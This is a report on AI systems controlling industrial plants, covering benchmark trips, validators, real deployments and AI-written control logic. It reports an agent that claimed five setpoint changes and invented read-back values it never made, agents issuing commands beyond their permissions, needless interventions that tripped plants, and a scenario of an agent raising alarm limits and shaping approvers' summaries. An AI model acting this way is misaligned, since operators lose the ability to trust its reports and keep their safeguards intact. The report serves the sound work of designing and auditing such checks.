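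GLM-5.2 caused a plant to trip by intervening when regulatory control would have handled the disturbance. The feed was varying at random and the pressure was normal, but the model diagnosed several faults at once, switched on both the overrides and the trims, cut production and moved setpoints. These changes drained the stripper, and the plant tripped after 16.5 hours.

The same model caused the remaining trip. It began correctly by identifying a composition problem and switching on the trims, but then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. The setpoint changes it made in response filled the stripper until the plant tripped.

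The validator had accepted every action the plant carried out in these episodes. Alhazmi attributes both of GLM-5.2's trips to sequences of actions that were each acceptable alone. Any check on single commands has this weakness. The simulation could also predict a safe outcome for an action that later contributed to a trip, because it did not include the true disturbance.

The level in the stripper caused all three trips. The validator protected a margin for pressure and temperature, but for levels it relied on the simulation to predict an actual trip. A margin for levels, or a limit on the total change since normal operation, might have stopped some of these sequences, but nobody has tried either on these episodes.

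### Acting when nothing is wrong

In 60 of the episodes with a model, the scenario needed no action. The model intervened anyway in 42 of them, and in 41 of those 42 it did no serious harm. At these average rates, a model in a plant with 100 such disturbances a year would intervene in 70 of them and cause one or two needless trips. The estimate for trips is very rough because it rests on a single trip by one model. Even a harmless intervention gives the operators another change to keep track of.

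For comparison, Alhazmi wrote a short table of rules that cut production when the pressure is critical, switch on the trims and overrides when an alarm persists, and adjust the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounds. With the same summary, actions and validator, the rules kept the plant within its limits as well as Sonnet 5 did at high effort. An owner who only wanted to avoid these trips could use the rules, which engineers can read line by line and test.

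The model was much better than the rules at finding causes. It identified the fault in all 15 episodes designed to cause a trip, while the rules identified it in 2. Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave the right answer at any call, and the rules work from alarm thresholds without forming a diagnosis. Knowing the cause helps maintenance staff decide what to repair. It could also help prevent a trip when the prepared responses are not enough, but no scenario in the benchmark tests that.

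### Other processes, other checks

The experiments cover laboratory equipment, simulated processes and a real plant. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), language models set the power of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cools one of them. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a model sets purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), a model writes programs for a laboratory apparatus that traps ions. The table adds three simulated plants, two from *From Detection to Action* and one from *OperAItor*, and the real air-drying plant that Joo and Kim used.

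| Process | What software checks before execution | What happens when proposals keep failing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mixing tanks and, separately, a simulated stirred reactor | Interlocks, operating limits and a simulated recovery | A fixed fallback takes over |
| Simulated reactor and distillation unit | Five versions, from valid commands only to a full simulation | Usually no new action |
| Simulated distillation column | Nine limits over 30 simulated minutes | The last accepted target stays in force |
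| Two laboratory heaters | Predicted temperature and permitted power | The best proposal so far goes ahead |
| Ion trap | Authorisation of each call and hardware limits | The call does not reach the hardware |
| Air-drying plant | Permitted setpoints, range, step size and total change | The setpoint stays as it is |

The heaters had the weakest safeguards, since a proposal could reach them without passing the checks. That is tolerable for equipment limited to 0.3 watts. The filter on the ion trap protects the hardware, for example by capping the radio-frequency power, but does not check whether the experiment makes sense.

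### What the checks rejected

In Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which blocked 25. Fifteen of the blocked commands were for a setpoint that was off limits for that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. Eleven of the 15 off-limits commands were for the chilled-water setpoint. The supplied plant knowledge included advice to adjust this setpoint together with another, so the agents' instructions evidently conflicted with their permissions. Without the layer, the agents would have changed equipment that the experimenters wanted left alone.

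In one run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported making five setpoint changes and, for four of them, gave values supposedly read back from the plant. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. No check on commands could have prevented this failure. Operators should therefore learn what an agent has done from the safety layer's log, never from the agent's own account.

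A validator that rejects many proposals isn't necessarily preventing harm. Rosenthal's validator intervened 590 times in 250 test runs, but in 534 of those cases the required operating point lay exactly on a safety limit. This is like telling a reactor's AI to run at 3,000 kPa and rejecting any proposal that reaches 3,000 kPa. At one operating point, the validator blocked the agent's first proposal every time. It also treated rounding errors of about one part in 100 million as violations until Rosenthal added a small tolerance. The validator did correct 318 actively harmful proposals. If those belong to the same 590 interventions, at least 262 of them occurred where the target and the limit coincided, so it is hard to separate the agent's errors from the effects of setting the target on the limit.

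In the same experiment, the agent sometimes abandoned the required purity altogether after a change in feed. The study compared two remedies, a validator and one extra line in the prompt. The validator cut the worst accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77, in the study's units, but the column still settled away from its target. The extra line reduced the number of runs in which the agent abandoned the required purity from six in ten to none. An owner would want both, because a prompt change only addresses a mistake that someone has already noticed.

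Even with good limits, the agent handled changes in the feed poorly, accumulating about ten times the error of a conventional predictive controller. It did better at reaching a new target far from normal conditions, where its error was at most 36 percent of the conventional controller's. Rosenthal recommends leaving routine disturbances to conventional control and using the agent only where the plant needs new targets.

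### Which checks prevented stops?

*OperAItor* allows the most direct comparison of checks. Its 20 scenarios include failed pumps, leaks and lost cooling, sometimes with two or three faults at once. Without an agent, the simulated plant stopped in 18 of the 20. The table gives the number of stops with an agent.

| Model | No check | Second call to the same model as judge | Simulation | Written rules | Rules and simulation |
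|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding every five minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding only on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The clearest gains came when the agent could act often and when the model was weak. A language model acting as judge was the least useful check. It let some harmful actions through and blocked some helpful ones. It was the same model as the agent, so it may have made the same mistakes.

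Without checks, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, issued no commands in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. Under the written rules, which required it to cite evidence and follow a procedure for each proposal, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. That requirement may have improved its performance more than the rejection of proposals did, though the experiment cannot separate the two effects. In a separate test, the rules blocked 12 of 20 proposals from an agent set up to break them.

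One leak shows how a valid command can do harm. When a drum of liquid was leaking, the unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without any agent. With the simulation check, the system reduced production and kept more liquid in the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

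In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, a search found no single available action that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked. If not, the right decision was to call for help or shut down, but an agent judged only on avoiding shutdowns has little reason to do either.

A validator can also reject bad proposals without ever getting a good one. In *From Detection to Action*, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable response to a stuck cooling valve in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini found one in only four of ten runs, and never after its first proposal had been rejected. Newer models would probably do better, but the experiment was easier than handling a real fault because the software told the models what had failed.

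Unusual events caused trouble on a laboratory production line too. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, reports that the line, which people monitored throughout, successfully carried out 88 percent of the operations that agents planned from 50 written tasks. In a separate set of 100 test cases, GPT-4o chose the right command in every routine case but in only 41 percent of the exceptions. For example, when a conveyor failed to move, the correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the model reversed the conveyor to clear an assumed jam. After training on examples from the system, it got all 100 cases right. That is encouraging for exceptions that resemble the examples, but an owner cannot collect examples of faults that nobody has foreseen.

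### What simulation leaves out

These experiments often pause the process while the model computes its answer. *OperAItor* paused its plant during every decision. In its fastest single-fault scenario, the plant stops 6.9 minutes after a pump fails, and the software takes up to two minutes to confirm such a fault. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took an average of 6.75 minutes per decision on the researchers' hardware, so its answer would typically have come too late on a running plant. GPT-5 nano took about two minutes with the same check and eight seconds without it.

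The heater experiment is a rare comparison of real equipment with its simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz found that decisions took an average of 34 seconds with the real heaters and 12 seconds with the simulated ones. The real heaters kept changing temperature while the model revised its answer, so its information went out of date and it needed more revisions. GPT-3.5's average error was about 35 percent larger than a conventional controller's on the real heaters and nearly three times as large in the simulation. Language models also made basic physics mistakes, such as ignoring heat loss. In one series of predictions, the model predicted a temperature rise of almost four degrees between 3 and 30 seconds, while the calculated rise was about half a degree.

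The experiments mostly leave out sensor faults. Alhazmi included none. *OperAItor* includes a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low in a reactor that normally runs at 3 bar, but its simulation check and interlocks both work from the true state of the plant. A validator in a real plant would have only the sensor readings.

The Tennessee Eastman scenarios also leave out hazards that engineers had not prepared a response to. In every scenario designed to cause a trip, switching on existing control components was enough to prevent the trip. The benchmark therefore doesn't test language models on unprepared-for hazards, where they might be most useful.

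The experiments are also short. Each configuration ran for 39 episodes of 48 hours, or 78 days of simulated operation, and each episode started afresh. Over several years, a real plant would gradually depart from the description the model receives. Small changes by the agent can also accumulate for longer than two days.

Neither Alhazmi nor *OperAItor* compared the models with human operators, so an owner cannot tell whether a trained shift team would have had more or fewer than three trips in 156 episodes. Operators might recognise a false alarm that led GLM-5.2 to intervene, or miss the imbalance that Sonnet 5 found. To make the comparison, the *OperAItor* software could run its 20 scenarios with people in place of the agents, giving both the same information and time to respond.

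## What safeguards surround AI that already controls real equipment?

Google had a learned model controlling real equipment by 2018, years before researchers tried language models on simulated plants. Other companies and laboratories have since done the same, usually giving the AI a narrow task and leaving the existing protection in place. The table separates advice from control, and learned models from conventional automation, because "AI" and "autonomous" can each describe several arrangements.

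| Deployment | What the AI can change | Advice or control | What makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2016 | Nothing directly | Advice | Neural networks |
| Google data centres, 2018 | Cooling equipment | Control | Neural networks |
| Two commercial sites, 2022 | Cooling settings | Control | Reinforcement learning |
| ENEOS Materials chemical plant, since 2022 | Valves on one distillation column | Control | Reinforcement learning |
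| Borouge petrochemical site, 2025–26 | No published list | Control, in a trial | AI agents of an undisclosed type |
| Purdue research reactor, 2026 | The position of one auxiliary rod | Control, in an experiment | A conventional loop, then reinforcement learning |
| US grid operations, 2026 | No published list | Mainly support for operators, in development | Various AI tools |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulation, which actions earn the highest score.

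### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's 2016 system recommended cooling settings, and operators carried them out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned from the advice but found it too laborious to implement. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. The later system therefore acts on the cooling equipment itself, in a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

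1. The AI, which runs in the cloud, receives readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and actions that break limits set by the operators. It then picks the one that should use the least energy.
4. The control system at the data centre checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

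The double check and the confidence estimate are two of eight safety mechanisms. Software also continuously checks the system for broken limits and switches the cooling to a neutral state if it finds one. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and control passes to them gradually to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. The cloud and the site communicate constantly. Operators can switch out of AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

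The local check still works if the cloud software has a fault or a message arrives corrupted. It adds little if the operators forgot the same limit in both checks or if both rely on the same faulty sensor.

The confidence estimate helps because the AI chooses among billions of possible actions, and some will look good only because the model overestimates their benefits. Suppose a billion actions would all save the same amount of energy, and the model's errors in estimating those savings are independent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best-looking action would then appear to save about six points more than it does. Real errors are not independent, so the effect is smaller. Discarding uncertain actions removes many of the overestimated ones, but the model can also be wrong when its confidence is high.

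At launch, the energy needed for a given amount of cooling was 12 percent below its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30 percent below. These results were measured, but changes in the equipment or the servers' workload could account for part of the improvement. They cover only the energy used for cooling. Google had kept the AI to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen it later.

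Cooling is a forgiving process because the site can usually cool more than it needs to if the AI fails. This wastes electricity but doesn't harm the servers.

### Commercial buildings

In 2022 Luo and colleagues at Google and DeepMind reported live trials, run with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies, in which a reinforcement-learning system controlled the cooling at two commercial sites. It saved about 9 percent of the energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. These savings are well below 30 percent, but they don't show that the AI had become worse, because the buildings, equipment and baselines were different.

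Keeping the system within its constraints was one of the main difficulties. A simple range check can enforce a limit on the chilled-water setting, but enforcing a limit on the building's temperature requires a model to predict how the current settings will affect it.

Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition, a product for the same market, in October 2026. It combines a digital twin with AI agents that can coordinate actions across a building's existing systems, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), and a pilot is under way at Nvidia's Voyager campus. But the company's chief technology officer said that people will run it for now (Lichtenberg, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, 2026).

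### A distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The chemical industry's best-documented case involves a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling, at a Japanese plant now owned by ENEOS Materials. Conventional controllers had failed to control this part of the process, so experienced staff adjusted the valves by hand. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning model from the automation company Yokogawa operated those valves for 35 days. It had to keep the column's liquid at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the companies announced that the plant would adopt the system permanently.

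This AI has more direct control than the one that proposes feed rates in the reactor example, because it decides the valve position itself, with no conventional control loop between a bad decision and the equipment. The engineers trained it in a plant simulator before connecting it, and it ran within the plant's existing control system.

Yokogawa reported that the system used about 40 percent less steam than manual operation. The result comes from most of a year in a working plant, so it is stronger evidence than the figures from most pilots. However, the comparison is with people turning valves, and conventional automation might do better on a column it can handle.

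The length of the trial matters for safety as well as savings. If a dangerous situation arises once a year on average, a 35-day trial has only a 9 percent chance of including one, compared with 63 percent for a full year. A year also covers all the seasons, which matters because outside temperature affects a distillation column. In their announcements, the companies did not report how often operators took back control of the valves or a protective system intervened.

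### Honeywell's trials at Borouge

Borouge, a petrochemical company, and Honeywell announced in 2025 that they would work on autonomous operation at Borouge's Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* reported that trials in live production indicated efficiency gains of "up to 20%", 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs.

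These numbers are hard to use because the companies gave no definition of efficiency, no baseline and no length for the trial. "Up to 20%" would be true if one unit gained 20 percent on its best day and everything else gained 2 percent. The claim about downtime is the least likely to be a direct measurement. If a plant normally has ten shutdowns a year, engineers would need more than 17 years of data, enough to expect about 175 shutdowns, to have a good chance of telling a 20 percent reduction from luck. A 20 percent figure from a short trial must come from a projection or from very few events. In its own later announcement, Honeywell (2026) claimed only that the trial "sees potential for" a significant increase in efficiency and better reliability.

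The Ruwais trial did involve control. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Ford (2026), a Honeywell author, describes an agent that found and corrected abnormal situations in closed loop "with minimal operator oversight". Ford argues that an AI needs clear limits on its authority and asks which guardrails owners should use, but does not name the ones used at Ruwais. Neither company has disclosed which settings the agent could change, how far or how fast it could move them, what checked its commands, how it was kept away from the safety instrumented system, or what took over if it failed. The companies may have handled all of this well, but an outside engineer cannot check.

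### What Honeywell has disclosed about Experion Cognition

Honeywell introduced its Experion Cognition product with the Borouge trial. According to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), the product normally runs on its own computers at level 3 of the Purdue Model, although it can run at level 2, and it needs no cloud connection. Honeywell can update the AI without changing the conventional control system underneath.

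A small language model converts the plant's written procedures into automated instructions. The plant's own experts verify each situation before operators can use it, so the model does not make up a response while the plant is running. This is a sensible use of people because an expert reviewing a procedure in an office has hours, while an operator approving a proposal during an upset may have minutes.

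The software can still apply a verified response in the wrong situation. One agent uses machine learning to recognise unusual behaviour in the process. If it mistakes weak cooling for a feed problem, it may carry out the verified procedure for feed problems. Situations the experts never considered have no verified response. Other agents follow fixed rules, and Honeywell suggests that plants start with those.

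Operators can pause Experion's AI, review what it intends to do, and allow or refuse the action, according to Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026). The AI can also act in closed loop, for example by replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value.

In that example, the AI can influence the plant without changing any setpoint. Suppose the reactor's pressure has risen to 2,850 kPa, but the AI treats the reading as sensor drift and substitutes 2,700. A conventional controller that cuts the feed by one unit for every 10 kPa above 2,700 would have cut it by 15 units. With the substituted value, it does nothing. A range limit on the AI's setpoints would not catch this, because the AI never proposed a setpoint. Designers could limit how far a substitute may differ from the raw reading and how long it may stay in use. The alarms and the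 safety instrumented system should keep using their own readings. Honeywell's offering manager said that the product maintains every critical safeguard, but Control Global's account of the presentation does not list them.

Most of the related pilots gave advice. Chevron used guidance on alarms, TotalEnergies used predictions of steam disturbances, and ADNOC Gas tested agents that look for faulty sensors and process anomalies. Honeywell says the platform predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes ahead in several pilots. That much warning is useful, but its value depends on how many predictions were false. If only one in ten warnings came true, the correct ones could still arrive an average of ten minutes ahead, but operators would soon learn to ignore all of them.

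The name "AI agent" does not identify the type of software. Honeywell's agents can use reinforcement learning, small language models or model-predictive control, which plants have long used, according to Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025). The published accounts do not show which of these corrected the problems at Ruwais.

Honeywell promised to start selling Experion Cognition in the third quarter of 2026, but the launch is unconfirmed. Forge Cognition, which came out in October, is a different product.

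### The Purdue reactor test

Researchers automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, from hundreds of miles away. Idaho National Laboratory announced the test on 13 July 2026 in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), though it is sometimes dated to September, when Patel (2026) covered it in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*. The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop and then added a reinforcement-learning model. The system connected computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia, and moved an auxiliary rod to smooth out small changes in power. Nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand.

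The safeguards are clearer than in most industrial trials because the Purdue team has published the design. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate systems. The reactor's controls move its three control rods and send data out through a data diode, so the digital twin cannot send commands back. The twin can command only a test rig in the reactor pool, which has its own controller and rod.

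Network separation alone would not make this safe, because the test rod changes the reactor's power even though its controller has no link to the reactor's controls. Much of the protection comes from the rod itself, which can make only small changes in the nuclear reaction. Designers could apply the same idea in a chemical plant by fitting a narrow bypass pipe that carries at most five units an hour and letting the AI control only the valve on that pipe. The pipe would still limit the flow after a software fault, whereas a fault could remove a software cap on the AI's commands to the main feed valve.

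Several other safeguards supplement that physical limit. One controller in the digital twin plans the rod's movement within limits on the reactor's power, the size of the nuclear effect and the rate of change. Theos and colleagues do not specifically say that these limits applied to the reinforcement-learning test. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the reactor's safety systems stayed in full control throughout.

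The team wants each complete cycle to take less than a second, which limits what the software can check. In separate tests, sending up to 2,000 encrypted signals took about 390 milliseconds. If the return message took as long, about 220 milliseconds would be left for deciding what to do. The team's most detailed simulations take 2 and 8.6 hours to run, so the twin uses fast approximations and is meant to forecast only ten seconds ahead.

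If the connection fails and readings stop arriving, an estimator uses a model to estimate the reactor's likely state until they return. The controller is then, in effect, working from a prediction, which becomes less reliable the longer the gap lasts. The twin also flags readings that differ too much from the forecast. At the threshold in one of the paper's examples, about 5 percent of normal readings would set off an alarm, or about 180 an hour at one check a second. The software can therefore add up alarms over time to distinguish a passing disturbance from a lasting fault.

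The announcement gives no figures for how steady the power was or how long the AI was in control, and it doesn't report whether any safety system had to act. The test is good evidence that a learned model can adjust a low-power reactor through a weak, isolated rod. A power station would need a separate case, since PUR-1 produces no electricity and is cooled by natural circulation.

### Grid control rooms

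Recent AI projects on power grids are closer to advice than to control. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, but funding a tool does not give it authority over switches or power stations. The German agent GridCompanion only advises.

Grids already use a great deal of automatic control. Conventional software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to balance supply and demand, and protective relays disconnect faulty lines far faster than a person could. Both follow rules written by engineers, so an "automated" control room may contain no machine-learning model.

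Grid operators have good reason to move slowly, because a grid has no backup equivalent to a data centre's extra cooling. Early uses will probably be those where an operator has time to compare the AI's advice with a conventional calculation.

### How often did a safeguard have to act?

Owners have mostly expanded the AI's authority in steps. Google first used AI for advice, then let it control equipment within narrow limits. Yokogawa started in a simulator, then ran its AI for 35 days, then for most of a year, before putting it into permanent use. The Purdue team ran a conventional control loop before a learned model. Ford describes the same approach at Honeywell, where each stage is supposed to provide evidence for the next.

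That evidence only partly applies to closed-loop control. Predicting alarms well does not show that a system can choose the right correction. When an AI only advises, operators also discard its worst proposals, so the effects of those proposals never appear in the plant's results. To learn what closed-loop control would have done, an owner should record every proposal, including the rejected ones, and later work out what each would have caused.

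Published accounts rarely report how often safeguards acted. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but give no such counts for any of them. These counts are possible, since Joo and Kim published them for their air-drying plant.

The missing numbers matter because a trial can end without an accident for very different reasons. Suppose two AIs each control a plant for 35 days and make a decision every five minutes, or 10,080 decisions each. One proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 decisions and the other once in 100. The checks in both plants miss one dangerous proposal in 100.

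| | Better AI | Worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals in 35 days | About 10 | About 101 |
| Expected number that reach the plant | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of a trial with no harmful event | 90% | 36% |
| Proposals the checks reject | About 10 | About 100 |

The worse AI would finish its trial with a perfect record more than a third of the time, and its owner could then truthfully announce a success. Counting rejections would show the difference within days. A low count doesn't prove the AI is safe, because the checks may be missing its worst mistakes, but a high or rising count is a warning that the plant depends heavily on its safeguards.

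Operators who can switch an AI off will tend to do so when conditions are difficult. If they ran the plant themselves for the hardest tenth of the year, the AI's savings and safety record would cover only the easier nine-tenths. Companies also have little reason to announce pilots they abandoned, so the public cases are probably better than average.

The record suggests that learned models can usefully control some real processes for months when they have a narrow task and the plant keeps its conventional protection. It does not show how much of the safety came from the AI's decisions and how much from the safeguards. Before giving an AI more authority, an owner could ask the supplier how many decisions the AI has made, which proposals each check rejected, when control switched to a fallback or operators took over, and which trips followed.

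## What changes when AI agents also build and maintain the safeguards?

Companies that let AI control real equipment have mostly given it one narrow task and left the safeguards to engineers. An AI agent can also work on those safeguards, for example by writing a controller's program, proposing a new alarm limit or drafting the hazard study used to decide which interlocks the plant gets. If it makes the same mistake in the control system and in the safeguard, the safeguard will not catch it.

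### An agent with no access to the valves

A model that proposes a feed rate returns one number, and a range limit can contain errors in it. An agent works towards a goal in a cycle. Fraunhofer IOSB describes the agent as taking in data, planning its next steps, acting or proposing an action, evaluating the result and adjusting the plan. The agent uses software tools, such as one that searches maintenance logs or one that reads and writes plant variables, so a single task can involve maintenance, engineering and control systems.

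Suppose the reactor's owner asks an agent to find 3 percent more output. The agent can use the maintenance records, the engineering workstation and the document archive, but it cannot operate any actuators. It notices that operators often cut the feed when the pressure alarm sounds at 2,800 kPa. It decides that most of these alarms needed no action and drafts a change to raise the alarm limit to 2,900 kPa. It also writes new controller code with a wider feed range, postpones a valve test that would stop production, and prepares the summary that the shift manager reads before approving these changes. The plant has then lost protection even though the agent has not moved a valve. If the pressure rises by 10 kPa a minute, the higher alarm limit alone cuts the operator's time to respond from 15 minutes to five.

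| Agent's work | How an error reaches the process | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing PLC logic | The controller repeats the wrong logic many times a minute | A test against requirements that someone else wrote |
| Changing alarm limits | The operator learns of a problem late or not at all | The original design calculation |
| Drafting a hazard study | Nobody builds protection against the missing hazard | A study by people who have not seen the draft |
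| Scheduling proof tests | A broken interlock stays broken for longer | A list of due dates that the agent cannot edit |
| Summarising the plant for an approver | The person approves a change on false information | Instruments that the agent cannot write to |

An agent's reasons for such changes can sound convincing even when the evidence is weak. For example, it might propose testing the pressure interlock less often because the last five annual tests found no fault. An interlock that fails on average once in ten years, ten times as often as the designers assumed, would still pass five annual tests in a row about 61 percent of the time.

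An agent that can change the limits also undermines the earlier argument that a range of 95 to 105 units caps the AI's error at 10 units. In Du and Chan's control model, a language model can supply constraints and thresholds as well as setpoints. If the agent can raise the upper limit from 105 to 125, one of its own mistakes could loosen the cap.

### How often is AI-written control logic right?

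A programmable logic controller (PLC) typically runs a scan every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, in which it reads the sensors, works through its program and updates the outputs. Automation suppliers now offer AI tools that write these programs from plain-language requirements. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ABB is building into its commercial engineering software, and lists competing assistants such as the Siemens Industrial Copilot.

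Spec2Control starts from a control narrative, the prose document in which a plant's designers explain how the plant should run. A chain of language-model calls picks a control strategy, connects standard software blocks, fills in setpoints and alarm levels, and adds interlocks. Another call checks the result for completeness. In 65 test cases, the system got 98.6 percent of the connections and 97.1 percent of the alarm mappings right.

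These are good figures, but a plant needs many connections. The diagram for one reactor in an ammonium nitrate plant has 32. If each is right 98.6 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, all 32 are right only 64 percent of the time. A plant with 1,000 alarms would have about 29 wrong mappings for the supervising engineer to find. Control narratives can also be inexact, inconsistent or incomplete, as Koziolek and colleagues point out, so even a faithful translation may be wrong for the plant.

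Other researchers have run the finished programs to see what they do. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared program outputs with those of reference programs after every scan. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested programs alone and inside larger plant projects. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected programs to simulated factory machines.

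| What the program had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile, after corrections from the compiler (Fraunhofer IOSB) | Well above 85% |
| Compile (Chen and colleagues) | 84% |
| Match the reference after every scan (Chen and colleagues) | 72% |
| Satisfy at least 80% of its formal properties (Tu and colleagues) | 73% |
| Match the reference outputs inside a plant project (Tu and colleagues) | 52 out of 100 |
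| Complete an easy task on a simulated machine, GPT-5.5 (Kim and colleagues) | 84% |
| Complete a hard task on a simulated machine, GPT-5.5 (Kim and colleagues) | 25% |

The tasks and models differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the tools. They do show that compiling is weak evidence that a program works correctly, since it only establishes that the controller can run it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

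In the hard tasks, independent jobs share equipment, much as several reactors might share one cooling system. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety constraint in 65 percent of the hard motion-control cases and 32 percent of the hard material-handling cases. The model had one attempt at each program and could not test it. Newer models would probably do better, and nobody has checked the simulated machines against real ones. Still, a plant's owner should expect the most trouble where processes interact.

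A test can also miss errors if it checks outputs too rarely. Chen and colleagues studied 157 programs that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs at some point. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. A wrong output that lasts one scan may be too brief to move a large valve, but it could start a pump or reset a latched trip.

Running the program against realistic inputs catches much of what compilation misses. In one refinery task from Tu and colleagues, the program had to output 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. The agent's draft compiled but gave 2,500 in both cases. A test with a simulated low flow exposed the mistake, and the agent corrected it. The robot maker KUKA has built this system into its engineering software, and Tu and colleagues report that development time in internal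 projects fell by an average of 45 percent. (Their plant-project score leaves out alarm and fault outputs, so it says nothing about how well the models write alarms.)

### What does formal verification prove?

A test tries some inputs, whereas formal verification uses software called a model checker to search every behaviour of a mathematical model of the program for violations of a stated property. For the reactor, the property might be that the program commands the feed valve to close whenever the pressure reading is 3,000 kPa or more. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds for every sequence of inputs that the model allows.

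*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) built this step into a team of AI agents that retrieve information, plan, write code, debug it and verify it. Kim and colleagues ran an adapted version with GPT-5.5 on their 100 tasks. The checker confirmed all the properties of 11 programs, which then completed their task in 37 of 40 simulated cases and never broke a safety constraint. It ran out of time on another 69 programs, which completed their task in 148 of 354 cases and broke a safety constraint in 85. The programs with completed proofs clearly performed better, though their tasks may simply have been easier.

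The proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. A checker can prove that an alarm sounds at 3,100 kPa, but it cannot detect that the limit should have been 2,800. A property can also hold only because its condition never occurs. "Whenever the feed exceeds 130 units, the valve closes" is true of any program in which the feed never gets that high. People make such mistakes too. When Tu and colleagues reviewed a published set of 117 verification tasks, they had to revise 53 to fix defects such as wrong constants, contradictions and properties that were always true.

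Under the 80 percent pass threshold in the table, a program with five properties can pass while violating one, and that property could be the one that governs the reactor's trip.

The tools cannot check some programs. In a separate check by Tu and colleagues, the checker neither proved nor disproved any of the 174 properties of programs that used a standard timer. Many safety functions need timers, for example to ignore a brief spike in a reading. In another system that Kim and colleagues tested, the checker examined the language model's description of its plan instead of the finished code, so a proof would not have covered mistakes made in writing the code.

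It is also hard to know how far to trust the checkers. Dantas and Cordeiro (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3*, point out that developers test checkers on private sets of programs, so the results can't be compared. They assembled 50 programs with known answers, including an input that triggers each violation. An owner could test a checker on such a set before relying on it.

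### How one misreading can defeat two safeguards

Suppose one document lists the limits for both of the plant's reactors, and the second has thicker walls. An agent setting up the first reactor reads the wrong column.

| | Correct value for this reactor | Value the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest feed rate | 105 units | 120 units |
| Pressure alarm | 2,800 kPa | 3,100 kPa |
| Pressure trip | 3,000 kPa | 3,300 kPa, if the agent also prepares the trip settings |

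Later, the AI that controls the feed proposes 120 units. The range check accepts it because the agent has set the limit to 120. Each extra percent of feed adds 20 kPa, so the pressure rises toward 3,100 kPa. It passes 2,800 kPa without an alarm, so the operator has no reason to look. If engineers set the interlock's trip point separately, the interlock shuts the reactor down at 3,000 kPa. But because the range limit and the alarm have both failed, the interlock must stop every excursion the operator would otherwise have corrected.

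If the trip settings come from the same column, the reactor runs at 3,100 kPa without tripping. On a day of weak cooling, the same feed would push the pressure towards 3,500 kPa. The trip acts at 3,300 kPa, which is the most the reactor can withstand. Because the pressure keeps rising for a while after a trip, only the relief valve would be left to protect the reactor.

The agent's paperwork would make the mistake harder to see. The settings for the feed limit, the alarm and the trip are consistent because they all come from the same column. If the agent also writes the test procedure, a technician will apply 3,100 kPa to the alarm, hear it sound and sign the form. The risk calculation on file still includes the alarm as a working safeguard.

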